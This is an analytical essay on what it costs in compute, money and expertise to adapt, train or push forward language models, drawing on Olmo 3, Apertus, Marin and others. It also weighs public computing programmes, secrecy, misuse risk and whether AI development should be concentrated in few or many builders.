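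An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give several inexperienced teams the same chips and an unfamiliar model to train. Some teams would have no agent, some would have an agent anyone can buy, and some would have a leading company's internal agent. An experienced team would do the same task for comparison. If the teams with the purchased agent wasted only slightly more compute than the experienced team, hiring experienced people would matter much less than it does now. If only the teams with the internal agent did that well, the company could retrain the agent without its private records and repeat the test to find out whether the advantage came from those records or from a generally stronger model.

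Outsiders could learn something with less effort by tracking the time between the end of a model's training and its release. That gap was about two or three months for the model behind Mythos 5.2. A longer gap would give insiders more time to do research with a model their rivals can't use.

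## Who can build a capable AI system today?

A group without a leading company's internal agents can still build a capable system, depending on its goal. It can adapt a model released by others, train a useful model from scratch, or train a frontier model. Computing costs range from thousands of dollars to billions.

### Three different tasks

Adapting an existing model is the cheapest way to build a capable AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. They put the cost of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on R1's reasoning at about $10,000, but this covers only a last step. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) quote $5.576 million for the chip time to train V3 itself, more than 500 times as much.

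A model adapted cheaply from an existing one can do well at some tasks and badly at others. In 2025 an open project called OpenThoughts made OpenThinker3-7B by training a small existing model on reasoning written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, without any reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a model of the same size that the non-profit Ai2 had trained from scratch. OpenThinker3 came close to Olmo on the AIME mathematics competition, with 68% to Olmo's 72%. It scored much lower on a test of following precise instructions, with 52 to Olmo's 88, and on safety tests, with 32 to Olmo's 71.

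More thorough adaptation costs more. After releasing its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which cost about $226,000 at the $2 per chip-hour Ai2 uses for its estimates. The model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. Ai2 had published the weights, data and code, so another group with the same chips could have tried this. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, reports that the largest post-training budgets have reached tens of millions of dollars.

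Olmo 3 32B has the most clearly documented costs of any useful model trained from scratch. Ai2 used up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days, 47 for pretraining and nine for post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That figure excludes salaries and the research behind the recipe, which the team developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The paper lists 30 core contributors, and paying each of them even $100,000 for a year would cost $3 million, more than the training itself.

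Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and its pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Staying at the frontier costs more than building one such model. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

| Task | Computing bill | Chips | People | Recent examples |
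|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | From about $10,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, and far more at leading companies | A few to a few hundred | Two to four engineers with a known recipe | OpenThoughts, Ai2 |
| Training a useful model from scratch | About $1 million to $20 million | About 400 to 4,000 | Roughly ten to a hundred, some with experience of earlier runs | Hugging Face, Marin, Ai2, Swiss universities, Arcee |
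| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions for one model, billions a year with experiments | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Mostly undisclosed, with veterans of earlier large runs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

The lower end of the second row is SmolLM3, whose chip time, including experiments, would cost just under $1 million at Ai2's price.

### What held each builder back

A builder's binding limit is whatever would have improved the model most if more of it had been available. Nobody can observe this directly, but some evidence comes from what builders say they gave up, and from comparing projects that had similar amounts of one resource but different amounts of another.

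A shortage of chips limited Ai2 in the last stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the extended reinforcement learning run when they ran out of computing power, although the model was still improving. They also didn't have enough computing power to test every combination of training tasks, and for the 32-billion-parameter model they reused a set of problems they had filtered for the smaller one. They had less trouble with engineering. In pretraining, their chips did useful arithmetic at 41% of peak speed, about the same as Meta's did for Llama 3 405B, though Meta had to coordinate sixteen times as many.

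The finished model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size in mathematics and did much better on one test of following instructions (68 to 37). It scored about ten points lower on graduate-level science questions. Ai2 trained it on a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Stanford HAI credits the model's results to pruning, deduplication and curation of data "alone", which can't be right, because Ai2 also relied heavily on distillation. Most of the 2.25 million examples in the first stage of post-training contain reasoning generated by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek's R1.

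In the second stage, Ai2 found that further imitation of Qwen 3 32B made Olmo worse. So the team paired each Qwen 3 answer with one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size, and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer. This raised Olmo's score on the 2025 AIME from 66% to 71%. Qwen 3 also graded Olmo's answers to open-ended questions during reinforcement learning. Ai2 could build an independent base model for a few million dollars, but its reasoning model relied a good deal on models from two Chinese companies.

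Ai2's staff had also received help from people at other organizations. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model in the series, thanks a team at the start-up MosaicML for sharing its experience of splitting models across chips and building the code Ai2 started from. It also credits LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland, with some of the computing power.

Marin, which began at Stanford, comes closest to being a university project. Before post-training, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 49 on Ai2's set of mathematics tests and 31 on code, compared with 62 and 40 for Olmo 3 32B. A shortage of chips can't explain the difference, because the two models used about the same amount of training compute (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Marin and 1.1 × 10²⁴ for Olmo).

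Much of Olmo's lead came from data that Ai2 used late in training. After 5.5 trillion ordinary tokens, the team trained two copies of the model, each on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and other material, including reasoning traces, and averaged their parameters. The mathematics score rose from 48 to 70, then fell to 62 after training on long documents. Some of this gain is probably specific to the tests. Olmo led Marin by less than two points on MMLU-Pro, which Ai2 hadn't looked at before the release. Still, data and the knowledge of when to use it seem to have limited Marin's model more than chips did.

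### A national model

The Swiss government supplied the chips to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists about a hundred participants, 17 of them in the core team. By the 6 × N × D rule, the run took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as much as Olmo 3 32B. At Ai2's cost per operation, it would cost roughly $12 million.

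Apertus nevertheless scored 40 on Ai2's mathematics tests, 22 points below Olmo, and 23 on code, 17 points below. Chips were evidently not the main limit on those skills. The project also had different aims. About 40% of its pretraining data was in languages other than English, drawn from a collection covering more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report results near or above those of comparable open models on multilingual tests. They also excluded pages from any website that had opted out of AI companies' crawling by January 2025, including pages collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Losing that much data is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap in mathematics unless the missing pages were unusually valuable.

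Some of the shortfall was probably due to a lack of know-how, or of time to acquire it. Developers lower the learning rate near the end of a training run, and the loss usually falls faster as a result, but the 70-billion-parameter model's loss curve hardly changed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the peak learning rate was too low, and write that their tight schedule left them no time to work out how the best rate changes with model size. They also doubled the batch size partway through training and deliberately left the learning rate unchanged. This may have added to the problem, because scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size would have raised it by about 40%.

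They also tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and they went back to the old format.

But the run also shows how much a new team can get right. The loss had no major spikes over 15 trillion tokens, even though the team used AdEMAMix, an optimizer Hugging Face had abandoned at 3 billion parameters because its runs kept diverging. Either the Swiss team chose better settings, or a bug Hugging Face later found in its own code had caused the divergence. In trials on small models, the Swiss design reached the same loss as a standard one with 30–40% fewer tokens. The finished model's weaknesses therefore came less from its network design than from its data and from decisions the team had no time to test at full size.

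Companies face other limits. Money limited the start-up Arcee, which couldn't afford to test its fixes for Trinity Large one at a time. DeepSeek was well funded and experienced, but it put much of its effort into methods that save memory and suit chips with slow connections. This suggests that chips were its main limit, though a company with plenty of chips might also use these methods to save money.

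### Would public computing power widen participation?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue for nationally funded computing, partly because one large shared facility is cheaper to buy and run than many small ones. They found that in 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as academic teams did. They want governments to prioritize work that companies neglect, such as testing large models, making them safer, and building models for neglected tropical diseases or under-resourced languages. They don't propose that universities compete with companies to build the most advanced models.

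Apertus is good evidence that public computing programmes can work, and BLOOM, which used French public computing time, was an earlier example. Both models fell short of the frontier, though. Apertus used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch speculatively estimates for GPT-5. A public programme with a few thousand chips can help more groups build useful models, but it won't produce a frontier developer.

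The main reason for doubt is the shortage of cluster engineers at universities, which Besiroglu and colleagues also describe. This was less of a problem for the Swiss project because thirteen of its listed contributors worked at the supercomputing centre, and the team built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM instead of writing its own training software. According to Stanford HAI, Switzerland and Singapore also have the most AI researchers and developers per head. A government without these advantages could buy the same chips and get a worse model.

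A public computing programme that paid for chips but not for experienced engineers would probably still produce a model. Marin started with one full-time employee and a lot of published advice, and its early mistakes wasted time and tokens but did not stop it. A programme without experienced engineers would waste more of its computing power, so a sensible budget would cover both chips and engineers.

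Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, is more optimistic about participation. He fears that a few companies or governments will control language models, but thinks the ability to train them is spreading. Anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots of the web, post-training is cheaper than pretraining, and engineers are learning to train models on computers that are far apart. Bengio and colleagues found that extra computing power in pretraining was still improving models, even though a growing share of progress came from post-training. This casts doubt on Stanley's argument that larger base models had stopped bringing large gains.

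Stanley also points out that the cost of running a model after training favours large companies. A standard model compares every token in its working text with every other, so twice as much text requires about four times as many comparisons. Reasoning models also generate far more text per answer. A university may be able to train a good model but unable to afford to run it for many users.

### Chips, secrecy and dangerous uses

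Anthropic's case for tighter controls on chip exports to China and Epoch's reasoning about a tenfold gap in compute both imply that hardware matters more than secret methods. Ai2's experience supports this view at its own scale, since it had some of the best public recipes in the world and stopped when its chips ran out. If secrecy were the main barrier, a complete public recipe should let poorer groups keep up with richer ones, but so far such recipes have only let them build models well behind the frontier. Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, was about level in mathematics with DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, but scored some 14 points lower on science questions.

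Secrecy still matters. Apertus used six times as much compute as Olmo but did worse in mathematics and code, so among groups with enough chips, know-how can determine who builds the better model. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different recipes from the ones Ai2 published, and nobody knows what a follower with a few thousand chips could build with theirs.

Bengio and colleagues think distillation and multi-site training have made developers less dependent on huge central clusters. They are right about adapting existing models. But distillation needs a teacher model, so it can't push the frontier forward, and neither they nor Stanley gives an example of a frontier model trained on scattered computers. Limits on chips probably do more than secrecy to keep a group from training a frontier model, but they probably do much less to keep it from using a copy of an older one.

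The same distinction weakens the claim that guarded know-how slows dangerous uses. OpenAI cited safety as one reason for withholding GPT-4's details, and Anthropic's McCandlish warned against giving others a roadmap. A malicious group that had to train its own model without this know-how would need more time and money, much as builders of nuclear weapons did. But most such groups would find it easier to adapt a model that is already public. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall open weights, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. OpenThinker3's low safety score suggests that a developer can also end up with weak safeguards unintentionally.

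For misuse risk, a company's decision to release weights matters more than its decision to publish training details such as the learning rate. Keeping methods secret still delays others somewhat. Open models have recently trailed the frontier by about six to eight months, and the delay helps only if companies and governments use it to prepare.

### Few builders or many?

The best-documented drawback of concentration is that outsiders can check less. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, and estimated that teams entirely from industry were 32 percentage points less likely to release their code than teams entirely from universities. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from commercial incentives. When a company does release a model, outsiders study it. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number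 of NeurIPS papers examining it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Researchers' independence matters too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite reports that Google dismissed an employee over a paper about the risks of large language models.

Model developers themselves depend on a few other companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. Even Ai2, whose models are meant to be an open alternative, trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia's chips and used other companies' models to generate training data and grade outputs. Public money can reduce a country's dependence on any one model developer, but it leaves most of the supply chain unchanged.

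Governments are also short of people who understand the technology. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers know little about how companies develop the most advanced models, and even less about models that companies use only internally. Besiroglu and colleagues add that regulators who don't understand the risks find it hard to write good safety rules.

The case for concentration is that a government can oversee a few developers more easily than hundreds, and that dangerous abilities spread more slowly when few can build them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models. A regulator can read 12 documents and question the people who wrote them, but has no comparable way to supervise everyone who downloads and adapts a model. Most of these commitments are voluntary, however, and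 having few developers is an advantage only if someone oversees them.

The two sides conflict less than they appear to. High costs already keep the number of frontier developers small, and a project the size of Apertus would not change that. Apertus was far behind the frontier, and comparable open models already existed, so its builders added little to the spread of dangerous abilities. Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend that leading companies allow their models to be examined without giving them away, either by granting approved researchers controlled access or by letting independent auditors test the companies' claims.

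Either would keep most of the benefit of having few developers while losing less scrutiny. Auditors would still have to know what to look for. Someone who has watched a training run fail to respond to a lower learning rate, or the loss jump after a change of number format, is better placed to question a company's account of its training. Apertus gave dozens of people in Switzerland that kind of experience.
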